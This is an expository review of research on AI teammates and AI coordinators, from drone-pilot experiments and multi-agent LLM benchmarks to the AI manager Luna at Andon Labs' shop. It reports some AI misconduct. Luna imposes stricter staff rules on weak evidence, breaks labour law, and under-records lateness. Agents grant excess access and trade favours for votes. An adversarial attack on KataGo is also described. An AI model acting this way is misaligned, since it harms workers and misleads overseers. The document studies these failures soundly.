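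*Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) compared 30 teams over five 40-minute missions. Ten teams had a computer program as pilot and ten had a novice. In the other ten, an experimenter flew the aircraft and followed a script for asking questions and passing on information at the right moments. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the program, which simulated human thinking with about 2,400 rules. The program understood only limited English, so participants had templates for writing to it.

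| Average result | Machine pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates among team members | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

The researchers also put "roadblocks" in the teams' way, such as a new target that appeared during the mission. The odds that an expert-pilot team would overcome a roadblock were about four times those of a novice-pilot team and seven times those of a machine-pilot team. The machine-pilot teams overcame somewhat fewer than the novice-pilot teams, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment therefore shows that machine pilots and inexperienced people both handle the unexpected much worse than a pilot who keeps information moving, but it doesn't show that the machine is worse than the inexperienced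 person.

In 120 earlier test runs with simple software partners, the program averaged 889 points, well above the novice pilots. With human partners, its score fell to 608. The aircraft and the task were the same and only the teammates had changed, so this kind of brittleness matters for any coordinator. In four missions the program stopped interacting with its teammates, even when they wrote to it clearly and on time. Cooke and colleagues replaced the missing team scores with statistical estimates, which probably makes the program look better than it was.

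### Rigid communication

Demir, McNeese and Cooke (2019), in *The Evolution of Human-Autonomy Teams in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems Operations*, looked for an explanation in when each team member sent messages. They recorded who had written in each minute of a mission and calculated how much of the recurring pattern belonged to longer repeated sequences. A score of 0 per cent means that nothing repeats, and 100 per cent means perfect repetition. Three sample teams, one with each type of pilot, scored 52 per cent (machine), 47 per cent (expert) and 34 per cent (novice). Over the whole experiment, machine-pilot teams were rigid, novice-pilot teams were unstable, and expert-pilot teams fell between the two and performed best. *Team situation awareness in human-autonomy teaming*, a further analysis of the programme's teams, found the same rigidity when it combined messages, controls and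 the aircraft's movements.

High rigidity scores in machine-pilot teams tended to come from stretches when nobody wrote anything, rather than from sticking to a script. The program could request what it needed, but it didn't recognise in time what its teammates needed. In the other teams, people asked fewer questions as the missions went on, and they seem to have learned to send information before anyone requested it. The number of questions in machine-pilot teams started low and hardly changed. When a new target appeared, these teams had little practice in volunteering information.

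This plausibly explains their poor recovery, but the evidence is correlational, and a weak pilot could have caused both the silence and the missed targets. The novice-pilot teams also coped badly, but they had the opposite fault.

*Coordination Restructuring in Team Training* (David, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) gives some independent support from emergency medical teams without machine members. The best teams switched more often between orderly and disorderly coordination, and also spent more time in the orderly state. During disorder, they kept to some standard procedures while speaking up and monitoring each other more. Weaker teams showed less initiative. These results suggest that a good team needs a routine it can leave and return to.

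Text messaging can also make communication breakdowns harder to notice. In an earlier comparison by Cooke and colleagues, recipients took an average of 10.5 seconds to open a typed message, while speech arrived at once. When the researchers later staged breakdowns in text chat, these went largely unnoticed, and the researchers dropped that measure. People who are used to waiting for replies don't treat a short silence as a fault. If the flood coordinator worked by text, it could lose contact with crew B for some time before any human or machine noticed.

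### Lost displays, a faulty pilot and a false report

In a third experiment, Demir and colleagues caused the failures themselves. Twenty pairs of participants worked as navigator and photographer with a pilot they believed was a machine. The pilot was a trained experimenter who imitated the program, including its limited vocabulary, so that the researchers could control when failures occurred. Each team flew ten missions in two sessions, one or two weeks apart.

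Some failures removed information from a screen, so the team had to get it from a colleague whose screen still worked. In others, the pilot misunderstood a message or failed to anticipate what a teammate needed, for example by flying on before the photographer had taken the picture. During a simulated cyber-attack near the end of the last mission, the pilot flew to a dangerous site while reporting that it was safe.

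As the missions went on, teams overcame more of the display failures but fewer of the pilot's own failures, and they dealt poorly with the attack. Missing information may be easier to handle than false information because people know what to ask for when a screen is blank, but have no reason to ask when a teammate confidently reports something false. However, the attack came only once, in the busiest mission, so teams had no chance to learn from it, and tiredness or workload may explain part of the result.

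One team that Demir and colleagues describe overcame every failure in its last mission, including the attack, and its members wrote to each other more during each failure. In a weaker team, the navigator took no part when the pilot malfunctioned. The experiment provides less evidence about rigidity. Demir and colleagues call the better team's communication more rigid, but its rigidity score was 48 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the weaker team.

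Once people notice that something is wrong, they still have to find the cause. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people commanded a naval battle game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Each adviser had information about only its own region. The players divided five aircraft between the regions over seven minutes and learned their final score at the end. They changed their strategy more after a bad result than after a good one, but often blamed the wrong decision or the wrong adviser. The official who reviews a failed evacuation could make the same mistake and reduce the coordinator's authority over landing places when the bus timetable was at fault.

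### From a pilot to a coordinator

The machine in these experiments was a teammate and not the leader, and the researchers did not vary its authority. Their figures are therefore not a basis for predicting how well boat crews would recover under an AI coordinator.

The finding most likely to carry over is that one member changed how everybody else communicated, which Demir and colleagues call entrainment. A coordinator exchanges messages with every crew, so its way of communicating could spread even further than the pilot's did. If it asks only for position and fuel, crews may stop sending anything else, and the helmsman's impression of the current will never reach it. The experimenter who played the expert pilot asked scripted questions, and software can easily do the same. Before each landing, a coordinator could ask what had changed since the last trip and tell the crew what others had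 found.

Other differences make the comparison less certain. A drone can't fly without its pilot, but a crew can land passengers without a coordinator, so a coordinator's silence may do less harm. A coordinator's errors could do more harm, because one wrong assumption can affect forty boats at once. The navigator and photographer could also correct the pilot with an ordinary message, whereas a crew under a binding order would have to disobey it.

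Training may help crews with this. In *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021) tested training in communication and training in how far to trust the machine. Teaching people about the machine's shortcomings appeared to keep their expectations realistic without destroying their trust. For the flood, that would mean telling crews before they leave that the coordinator's map cannot show a missing bridge.

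### When a hidden expert plays the AI

Poor results could come from what a machine does or from what people believe about it. Researchers can try to separate these causes by having a person secretly play the machine's role.

In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (Qin, Lee and Sajda, 2025), teams of three steered a virtual spacecraft through rings. One member controlled left and right movement, another controlled up and down, and the third controlled speed. Each had a different view. Ten teams consisted of three newcomers. In twelve others, two newcomers worked with an experimenter who knew the task well and spoke through a voice changer. The researchers introduced this teammate as "Alice", an advanced AI.

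The teams with Alice should have had an advantage, but they passed significantly fewer rings. Their human members pressed the controls more often, talked less and had wider pupils, a sign of arousal. Over three sessions they came to trust Alice more, and by the last they rated her about as highly as the other teams rated their human colleague, but their performance did not catch up. As in the search-and-rescue experiments, people's opinion of an AI did not reliably show how well the team was doing.

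Qin and colleagues found a significant gap on the intermediate and hard rings but not on the easy ones, and concluded that an AI teammate does more harm as tasks get harder. Their scoring makes this conclusion uncertain. The rings in each trial went from five easy ones to five hard ones, and the trial stopped as soon as the team missed one. A team that missed an intermediate ring therefore also lost every hard ring after it.

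The experiment doesn't isolate belief completely either. Alice's operator used a monitor and keyboard while everyone else had a headset and hand controller, which might have made the spacecraft harder to steer together. The researchers also ran the all-human teams before the Alice teams. Alice's altered voice cannot be the whole explanation, because the gap was just as clear in trials where nobody could speak.

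The drone researchers had tried something similar, with weaker effects. All 20 teams had a novice human pilot, but the researchers told half of the teams that the pilot was synthetic. Those teams liked the pilot more, felt less burdened and gave more suggestions. Cooke and colleagues found almost identical mission scores, 256 for these teams and 259 for the others, though a later analysis found that the teams with the supposedly synthetic pilot photographed targets less efficiently. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the people in those teams said they had suspected that the pilot was human. The question was leading, but many may never have believed that the pilot was synthetic.

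These experiments make it likely that the label "AI" can change how people work, but they don't establish how large the effect is. If it is large, a more capable coordinator won't remove it, and an organisation could test the coordinator's software thoroughly and still be surprised by how its crews behave.

### Why more automation can make failures worse

In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined the results of 18 experiments that varied how much of a task a machine took over. More automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload. But when the automation failed, people who had relied on more of it performed worse and understood the situation less well.

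The harm was most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to help choose actions. An AI coordinator crosses that line as soon as it recommends an action, which is lower than the ladder of authority suggests. If it tells crew B that the ground around the church will flood in three hours, it is analysing information, but if it also suggests landing at the bridge, it is helping to choose an action, even if the crew may ignore the suggestion. Limiting a coordinator to advice therefore doesn't by itself avoid the trade-off. To avoid it, the coordinator would have to give crews only its forecasts and let them choose where to land.

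*Teammates Instead of Tools*, a newer experiment with teams of several drones, found part of the same pattern. The two higher levels of autonomy reduced people's stress and workload and improved performance, but people had trouble catching the machine's mistakes when their role was to veto its decisions. Their trust ratings did not differ significantly between the levels, so asking them how much they trusted the machine would not have revealed the problem.

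In 2020 Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off among professional operators in a realistic nuclear power plant simulator and did not find it. Much of the laboratory evidence comes from students doing simplified tasks, while experienced operators have procedures, colleagues and other instruments to fall back on. Professional rescue crews may be more like those operators, and volunteer crews more like the students.

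In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why such failures are hard to manage. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest, usually the hardest parts, to people. Operators then mostly watch, so their skills fade from lack of practice, and people are bad at watching for rare events. When the machine fails, operators have to take over in unusual conditions that demand more skill than normal work. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

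Bainbridge's paper is an argument about industrial control rooms, not an experiment. Recent evidence from medicine supports her point about fading skills. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on Polish doctors who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was observational, so something else that changed at the same time may have caused the drop.

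Boat crews under an AI coordinator would keep their skills in steering, reading the water and handling passengers because they would still do these things every day. But they would get less practice in planning with each other, the skill they need when the coordinator fails. Regular exercises with the coordinator switched off would preserve that skill, though the organisation would have to accept some slower days.

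David Woods, who studies how complex systems cope with surprise, observes that every team and machine has limits. He uses the term "graceful extensibility", the opposite of brittleness, for the capacity to stretch when events exceed those limits, usually by drawing on spare resources or help from neighbours. He warns that a unit close to using up its capacity must get help before it runs out, because afterwards it can no longer keep up with events.

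This gives a reason to distrust a coordinator that always finds the most efficient plan. If all forty boats are fully booked, none can go to crew B when the bridge turns out to be missing. Holding two boats back looks wasteful on days when nothing unexpected happens, and software that maximises trips per hour will send them out unless someone has specified that they are a reserve.

Woods's theory is difficult to test because it is easy to wait until a team has succeeded or failed and then say whether it could stretch. Measures such as relaxation time help because researchers can define them before they know the outcome. But the drone researchers also chose in advance which failures the teams would face, so they had foreseen even those that went beyond the teams' training.

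### Language-model teammates

The program in the drone experiments had trouble with ordinary typed English, and ambiguous messages could make it malfunction. Current language models do not have that weakness, and they can explain what they are doing and send an update whenever a situation changes. Part of the old finding about poor communication is therefore out of date. In a 2025 experiment by Harang Ju and Sinan Aral, more than 2,000 people made advertisements with either another person or a language-model agent, and those paired with an agent sent more messages than those paired with a person.

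But making advertisements involves no failing displays or false reports. The maze and hidden-profile experiments, which also used language models, introduced no failures during the task either. *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 133 studies published from 2007 to 2024 and concluded that researchers often neglect adaptability, although real teams depend on it. There is still little evidence on how people recover from failure when working with a language model.

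The older findings about people are more likely to remain true than those about the machine. Better language doesn't stop people from paying less attention when a system is usually right, or restore skills they no longer practise, and fluent explanations might make them check less. A language model that writes well also might not give the right fact to the right person during a surprise, because it can still fail to identify that a crew needs to know about the gauge readings.

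The drone task would be a good way to test this. Researchers could have a current language model act as the pilot, keep the novice and scripted-expert teams for comparison, and introduce the same roadblocks. They could then let the model lead the team and assign targets, and see whether the navigator and photographer still speak up when its orders stop making sense.

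## Simulated tests of AI in charge

Researchers can already test a language model in charge of a whole team if the workers are also software. Most of these tests involve hidden or scattered information, and very few include an event that nobody planned for.

### Twenty projects and three ways to manage them

Masters and colleagues built a simulator, Manager Agent Gym, to test the kind of AI office manager they had proposed. It contains 20 projects, such as launching an airline route, applying for a banking licence and responding to a data breach. The workers are AI agents and simulated humans, some of whom join or leave partway through. The simulated client's priorities often shift from speed to quality, and then to compliance with the rules.

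The manager sees the plan and the messages but not necessarily the finished work or the client's current priorities. It can inspect tasks, list idle workers, message people, and assign tasks one at a time or all at once. It can also restructure the project by adding, removing or splitting tasks, rewriting their instructions, or making one task wait for another. Because it takes one action per time step, it can't look at finished work and assign more in the same step.

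Masters and colleagues tested three ways of having GPT-5 manage and ran every project five times with each. In the first, the software picked the type of action at random and GPT-5 only filled in the details. In the second, GPT-5 reasoned step by step before choosing each action. In the third, it read the starting chart, assigned every task to the most suitable worker and then did not intervene again.

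| How GPT-5 managed | Goal completion | Keeping to constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.135 | 0.432 |
| Reasoning before each action | 0.313 | 0.589 |
| Assigning everything at the start | 0.502 | 0.475 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1. For goal completion, another language model judged 10 to 25 deliverables per project, weighted by importance. A project scored zero on constraints if the team broke a hard rule, and lost points for smaller lapses.

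The manager that reasoned at every step completed about 80 per cent of the tasks on its chart but earned less than a third of the points for deliverables. It kept splitting tasks and adding dependencies between them, so one slow simulated human could delay every later task that depended on theirs. Its projects took 46.9 simulated hours on average. Assigning every task at the start let more work run in parallel and greatly shortened 16 of the 20 projects. Masters and colleagues concluded that a manager's interventions can do active harm.

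Intervening helped managers meet constraints because many of the checks concerned deadlines, sign-offs and records. A manager that acts throughout a project can add a legal review and delay the signature until it is done, which takes time but satisfies the rule. The manager that assigned everything at the start couldn't do this, and it met constraints only slightly better than the random one. The difference was larger in paperwork-heavy projects such as contract negotiations, at 0.579 against 0.419.

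The workers achieved more when the manager left them alone, which shows that constant intervention can hurt a team's work and seems to support mission command. But the starting chart was sound, nobody gave the manager false reports, and the changes in staff and priorities were of a familiar kind. The result therefore doesn't show that a coordinator could safely hand out assignments once and ignore the news about the bridge. Scores also varied widely, so the average ranking may not hold for a particular project.

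Masters and colleagues found that GPT-5 completed more of the goals than the older GPT-4.1 but did not keep to constraints noticeably better. It split tasks 14 times as often, sent fewer than half as many messages and made about an eighth as many status checks. GPT-5 is now several generations old. If newer models have gone further in that direction, they may plan very well from old information but seldom check whether it is still correct.

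More recent models still gain surprisingly little from elaborate management. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave AI systems a stream of computing jobs to run on one machine with limited memory. The model in charge decided when to start each job, how many to run at once and what to delegate to other agents. With ten jobs, Claude Opus 5 scored 79.7 per cent, close to the 81.5 per cent it scored when it did the same jobs separately. With twenty jobs, it scored 62.5 per cent, compared with 75.5 per cent separately. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the five systems on the ten jobs done separately, but its score fell by 14.5 points when they arrived as a stream.

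Most of the loss under the heavier load came from jobs the systems never started, didn't finish in time or finished only after overrunning the memory limit. Running one job at a time worked poorly, but a fixed rule of two at a time came within four points of the best policy any model managed on its own. Anyone thinking of giving an AI authority over forty boats should therefore compare it with a simple dispatch rule as well as a human dispatcher.

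### The car company and the slump

A 2024 business simulation included a shock. According to heise online's *AI as boss*, researchers at the University of Cambridge had 344 people run a virtual car company. The players were students at Asian universities and managers from a South Asian bank. Each round offered more than 500,000 combinations of decisions, and a virtual board could dismiss the chief executive.

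The researchers compared GPT-4o with only the two best students and the two best managers, so the experiment doesn't show where it would have ranked among all 344. It beat these four on almost every measure of company performance. But after a market slump modelled on the Covid-19 pandemic, the board dismissed GPT-4o sooner than any of the students. It had pushed as hard as it could for growth and profit, while the best students had grown more cautiously and kept their companies adaptable.

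The bank managers made the same mistake as GPT-4o, and the board also dismissed them sooner than it dismissed the students. The weakness was therefore a strategy with no slack, which people choose too, like the coordinator's plan to book all forty boats. GPT-4o is an old model, and one game is little evidence of what its successors would do. The tests by Masters and colleagues and by Zhu and colleagues used stronger models but no comparable shock, so we can't tell from them whether the weakness has gone.

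### Hidden pieces and unusual moves

Board games make it easier to separate the effects of missing information from those of unfamiliar situations. In Stratego, players can't see the ranks of their opponent's pieces. Google DeepMind (2022) reported that its program DeepNash ranked in the all-time top three among human experts on the largest online Stratego platform. The program in *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) then reached a "vastly superhuman level" for a few thousand dollars. In Generals.io, a faster strategy game that also hides much of the board, the program in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) beat the two strongest human players by 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

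These programs learn by playing against themselves an enormous number of times. They can't see the hidden pieces, but they learn to play well against the likely arrangements. So missing information alone gives people no lasting advantage over a machine in such games.

Both players in Go can see the whole board, yet strong Go programs have lost to play that most amateurs could counter. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, although it lost to amateurs. Its main tactic was to get KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, and then to surround that ring itself. KataGo did not detect the danger until it was too late. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the tactic and won 14 games out of 15 without a computer's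 help. In 2024 the researchers tested three defences, and newly trained attack programs got past all of them.

A program can thus handle hidden information very well, or see the whole board, and still have no protection against a kind of position it rarely met in training. Similarly, an AI coordinator's success in a hundred ordinary floods would be weak evidence of how it would handle an unusual one. However, attackers found KataGo's blind spot by deliberately searching for it, and a flood involves no such search. Unless it has an enemy, as models in war-planning trials do, a coordinator may go for years without meeting the situation that defeats it.

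The games don't show that people would do better in a strange flood. They also contain no fundamental surprise, because the rules are fixed and both players know them. Nothing in Stratego is like losing a bridge that the designers assumed would stand. Boat crews, unlike Stratego pieces, can also refuse orders and report things that whoever directs them can't see.

### Facts scattered among several agents

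AI agents that hold different facts often fail to combine them. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile puzzles, the type that Weidmann and colleagues gave to human leaders. In one, four agents choose where to evacuate people. They all know that a bridge leads to a city with well-supplied hotels, that a tunnel leads to a town with shelter, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to a hill. Each agent also knows one of four other facts: the river is just below the bridge, a dam upstream is about to release water, a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and a fire has blocked the truck. Together these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, so the hill is the right choice.

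Across 15 models, groups of agents with the facts split among them chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time, while single agents with all the facts were right 80.7 per cent of the time. The best groups, running Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67 per cent. Li, Naito and Shirado also gave three of the puzzles to people. GPT-4.1 reasoned better than the people when given all the facts (73 per cent correct against 60). But it was worse at finding out what others knew, and did less well than the people after discussion when the facts were split up (23 per cent against 39).

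Larger groups gained less from discussion, which added 35 percentage points in groups of three and less than one in groups of seven. The agents could use the facts once they had them. On 18 of the puzzles, GPT-4.1 groups rose from 4 to 93 per cent correct when each agent's first message had to include everything it knew. Groups reached 80 per cent with a less demanding routine, in which each agent shared one or two facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong before anyone voted. An AI coordinator could easily ask every crew for the same information before choosing a landing place.

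Newer models can pool facts well if their designers tell them how. *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (He, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of Qwen3.8 agents with lone agents that used the same amount of computing. Groups that forwarded their facts to each other did about a third better, even though the study counted the lone agents as correct if any one of them got the answer. When the researchers limited how much each agent could read, identical agents began handing their reading allowance to one member, which read for the rest but had no power to command them. Accuracy then rose by 18 percentage points.

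*TeamGym* tested eight models on legal, financial, medical and software problems, using a coordinator that chose which team members to question. The success rate fell by 22.9 percentage points when the decisive facts were split among the team, and by another 19.9 when members had to find those facts in source documents.

Part of the loss came from the coordinator's questions. In the finance problems, *TeamGym* found that a coordinator running on Qwen3 models did worse than a rule that let everyone speak in turn. The gap was widest when one member held nearly all the facts, because a narrow question drew out only some of them. The extra loss in these cases disappeared when the researchers replaced the question with "It is your turn to contribute."

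Open questions can also draw misleading replies. In a set of tax problems, some members had plenty of documents but none of the decisive facts, and their messages misled the agent that made the final decision. Deleting those messages raised the agent's success rate from 21 to 69 per cent. With forty crews on the radio, the coordinator would need some way to tell important reports from unimportant ones.

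Specific questions work well when the coordinator knows what information it is missing. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) gave one agent an error code and another the manual for looking it up, and allowed only very short messages. Teams running Qwen3.5 answered all 100 cases correctly when the first agent sent the code before the second replied, and 74 when the second had to send whatever would fit without knowing the code. An AI coordinator that needs the water level at the school should ask for it directly. But if it assumes a bridge is permanent, it won't ask whether the bridge is gone, so it also needs to ask routinely what has changed.

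Chu and Shen also show why crews should send facts rather than estimates. Suppose one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. Each can accurately report a 50 per cent chance that the right connector arrived, but combining those estimates doesn't show whether it did, while combining the two facts would. A crew that reports "landing probably unsafe" leaves out the facts the coordinator needs to reroute the buses.

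Having the facts doesn't guarantee success. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated a fully booked clinic where urgent patients needed same-day appointments and the medical details arrived over several calls. A single Claude Opus 5 agent handling every call succeeded 85 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent for a team with one agent per caller. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 93 and 57 per cent.

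In four fifths of the Opus 5 team's failures, at least one agent had learned every relevant fact by the end. The agents often booked a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. The researchers then told them firmly to insist on a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. With these instructions, the team's success rate across all the scenarios rose from 71 to 95 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. The instructions served much the same purpose as a clear statement of intent with limits.

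The latest models still have trouble working in teams. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) scored 19 models on eight aspects of teamwork with software partners. GPT-6 Astra got 100 on the easiest and 16 on the hardest, where GPT-6.1 Sol got 19 and Claude Opus 5.5 got 8. In *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026), teams of coding agents with separate workspaces tackled 250 scenarios. Of these, 104 were completed by at least one of three frontier teams, and only 18 by all three. No team broke an explicit ban on editing a file of secrets. When frontier teams misjudged which files to edit, they always left required files unedited.

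### Giving the team a leader

Paliskara and colleagues also tested whether a team lead helps. Between 4 and 16 agents, each working for a different researcher, shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents got 30 per cent of the best possible value from the budget, while one agent that saw every request got 64 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues then added a lead with no jobs of its own. In some runs only the lead could start or stop jobs, and in others it could only advise.

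Teams with either kind of lead did better than leaderless teams at every size. When the leads were told to rank jobs by value, their teams also beat the single agent in groups of four and eight, even though the single agent could see everyone's requests from the start. Much of the benefit of central control therefore came from having someone set priorities, which a lead could do through advice alone. Software agents probably follow advice more readily than a tired volunteer crew would.

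A leader also has to decide how much its workers may do. In *ClawArena-Team* (2026), one model created a team of subordinate agents and gave them access to folders. None of the 12 models tested reached 50 per cent precision, so more than half of the access each one granted was unnecessary. An AI coordinator might similarly give crews more freedom than their tasks need. That would be less serious in a flood than giving agents unnecessary access to a company's files.

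Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, gave a manager the power to reward and punish. Five agents each received 20 tokens a round and chose how many to put into a shared pool. The pool grew by 60 per cent and was split equally among everyone, so each agent earned most by contributing nothing while the others contributed. The manager saw each agent's contribution, but the workers saw only the total. In many of the experiments, the group elected a manager every five rounds.

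The researchers ran six models in June 2026, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 3, most of which were old by then. Grok contributed in 16 per cent of its turns without a manager and in all of them with one. Qwen Plus never contributed without a manager and did so in 56 to 76 per cent of its turns with one, but it kept breaking its promises. GPT-4o was a reliable contributor but a mediocre manager, while Grok was an unreliable contributor but a good manager, so a model's behaviour as a worker is a poor guide to how it will manage.

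Groups running a single model kept their manager through all 27 elections, and mixed groups changed managers in only 4 of 48, partly because votes against the manager were split among several rivals. When the manager's post was paid, five of the six models traded favours for votes. Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times and gave no measure of uncertainty, so small differences between models mean little. The results are still evidence against relying on a vote among AI agents to replace a bad coordinator.

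This manager also had better information than its workers, so the experiment didn't test crew B's situation, where the reverse is true. A coordinator with an old map could punish a crew for not reaching a bridge that no longer exists, and other crews might then follow the map to avoid a penalty.

### Software workers and people

In the same game, Seyedin and colleagues told some agents that the other players were human. Five of the six models behaved almost exactly as before, whereas people's willingness to cooperate reliably shifts with the group they think the other players belong to. The spacecraft teams with "Alice" also passed fewer rings than the all-human teams, even though the person playing her was an expert. Tests with a software crew that treats an AI coordinator like any other teammate can't detect such an effect.

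Simulated workers also don't risk losing a boat and aren't responsible for passengers. They don't grow resentful after a week of bad assignments or start to trust a coordinator that once got them out of trouble. The simulated humans in Manager Agent Gym slowed projects down only in ways their designers had chosen, so tests like this are better for measuring how a coordinator handles missing facts than how it handles real surprises.

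If the workers run on the same model as the coordinator, they probably share its blind spots. He and colleagues note that copies of one model tend to make the same errors. A human crew is useful partly because it makes different errors, so a test with identical agents will tend to underestimate what the coordinator loses by overruling a human crew.

Simulated tests can also underestimate an AI coordinator. One that fails to get facts from GPT-4.1 agents may do better with people, who shared what they knew more successfully in the HiddenBench puzzles. But those people were taking part in a discussion, and a crew may not speak up if it expects that nothing it says will change its orders.

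## AI managers and algorithmic orders in real workplaces

In April 2026, Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents, opened two small businesses as experiments, each with a language model as manager and people as staff. Luna, an agent that runs on a version of Anthropic's Claude, manages Andon Market, a boutique in San Francisco. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Café in Stockholm. Neither has a body, so each depends on cameras, messages, records and its staff for information about what is happening on the premises, much as the flood coordinator depends on its crews.

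### Running a shop from still images

Andon Labs rented the premises for three years and gave Luna, an AI manager, a $100,000 budget, a company card, internet access and one goal, to run a profitable shop. Luna picked the stock, set the prices and hours, and hired the staff, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Thirteen days after the opening, Luna reported in *On Running a Real Business* that it was making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input. It took problems it couldn't solve, such as a broken checkout tool, to a human "Board".

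Luna can look at still images from a security camera. Claw Times, a news site, reports that Luna added stricter phone rules to the staff handbook after observing an employee using a phone during a slow hour. A still image can show that somebody is holding a phone, but not whether a customer has just left or the employee is answering a message from Luna, so it was weak evidence for a rule that applied to everybody.

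Other mistakes had nothing to do with what Luna could see. The day after the opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. This was a memory failure that an ordinary scheduling program would probably have prevented, if Luna had been required to read it each morning. Luna also ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 it didn't need up for sale, and it tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan to paint the shopfront. Luna could have checked the quantity and the location before acting, so these two mistakes were failures of judgement or checking.

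The most revealing incident about authority happened in June, when John Torous and Jill Noorily, of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division, tried to buy two mugs. Customers order by talking to Luna on a telephone, but Luna was offline. The employee in the shop couldn't take cash, a card or an online payment because nobody had authorised it. According to The Next Web, the purchase took about two weeks of emails, with failed payment links and contradictory instructions, and the mugs arrived broken.

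The employee knew everything needed to complete the sale and lacked only permission. Crew B would be in the same position at the missing bridge if it were ordered to stop and ask for instructions. An outage is a foreseeable form of degraded information, so a standing rule could have covered it. For example, staff could take payment and write down the sale whenever Luna doesn't answer. Such a rule would have been useful however well Luna reasoned.

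### Seventeen late arrivals

On 14 August, Andon Labs announced that Luna had fired an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. In the post, which The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes, the company said this was, to its knowledge, the first time an AI boss had fired a human, but admitted that "we had to remind her to act".

Before it hired anyone, Luna wrote an attendance policy. Three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days led to a formal written warning, and repeated lateness could lead to dismissal. Luna then lost track of the handbook containing the policy. TechFeed, a Japanese site summarising a report in The Decoder, reports that Luna formally recorded only 6 of the 17 late arrivals and let the other 11 pass without comment. On one shift that the employee worked alone, the shop opened 68 minutes late.

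*What Happens When AI is in Charge?* (2026), by the human resources consultancy Employment Practices Solutions, describes what happened next, drawing on Time magazine's account. A member of the lab's staff asked Luna to find and review the handbook. Luna identified the repeated lateness and recommended a formal warning. The staff member then told Luna that the employee had already received several warnings offline, described something going wrong on every shift, and asked Luna to consider whether this was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Luna had advised giving the news in a conversation, according to Pirate Wires (2026), so a person delivered it.

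Luna was at the advising level on the ladder of authority. It could set prices and schedules on its own, but it could not fire anyone on its own. The headlines about an AI firing a worker omit this limit.

Missing information explains only a little of the delay, because Luna had data on enough late arrivals to detect a pattern even without the offline warnings. Lost memory explains more, because the handbook had dropped out of the material Luna was working from, although Luna could still find it when told to look. An old map carries a time stamp, but a rule that has dropped out of an agent's working memory leaves no sign that anything is missing, so a coordinator can't detect the loss by checking the age of its data.

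Even without the handbook, a manager should notice that an employee is late for three shifts in four. Luna had told staff not to worry about being late, and The Next Web reports that Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training for months without taking contractual action. The remaining faults were therefore that Luna was too lenient and did not act until someone prompted it. Lukas Petersson, the lab's chief executive, said a human manager would have fired the employee much earlier.

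The final recommendation is weak evidence of Luna's judgement, because it followed what the lab itself called a "leading question". Luna changed its advice from a warning to dismissal after receiving both new facts and a strong hint, and nobody can tell from one case which of them changed the answer. Leading questions are also a problem for human oversight, because an official who asks an AI coordinator whether crew B is really up to the job may get her own opinion back and mistake it for an independent one.

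The Star reports that when Andon Labs replayed the case with other models, the most advanced ones reached the same verdict as Luna, while weaker ones were more hesitant. LobsterBlog reports that in the lab's tests of conflicts between staff and business interests, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 sided with the employee 63 per cent of the time, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sided with the business 74 per cent of the time. An employer that changes the model behind its AI manager may therefore change how it treats its staff, even if its rules stay the same.

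A replay tests only what a model concludes when it is given the records and asked to review them. Finding out whether the model would raise the matter itself, while ordering stock and answering emails, requires having it run a shop for weeks.

Leniency could also do harm. LobsterBlog reports that an employee who was saving for a car asked for a shift on every day of May. Luna agreed, which broke California labour law. Luna had the information to avoid this, since it had seen the request and the law is public. Petersson expects later models to err in the other direction, because developers increasingly train them to be "more ruthless and follow goals".

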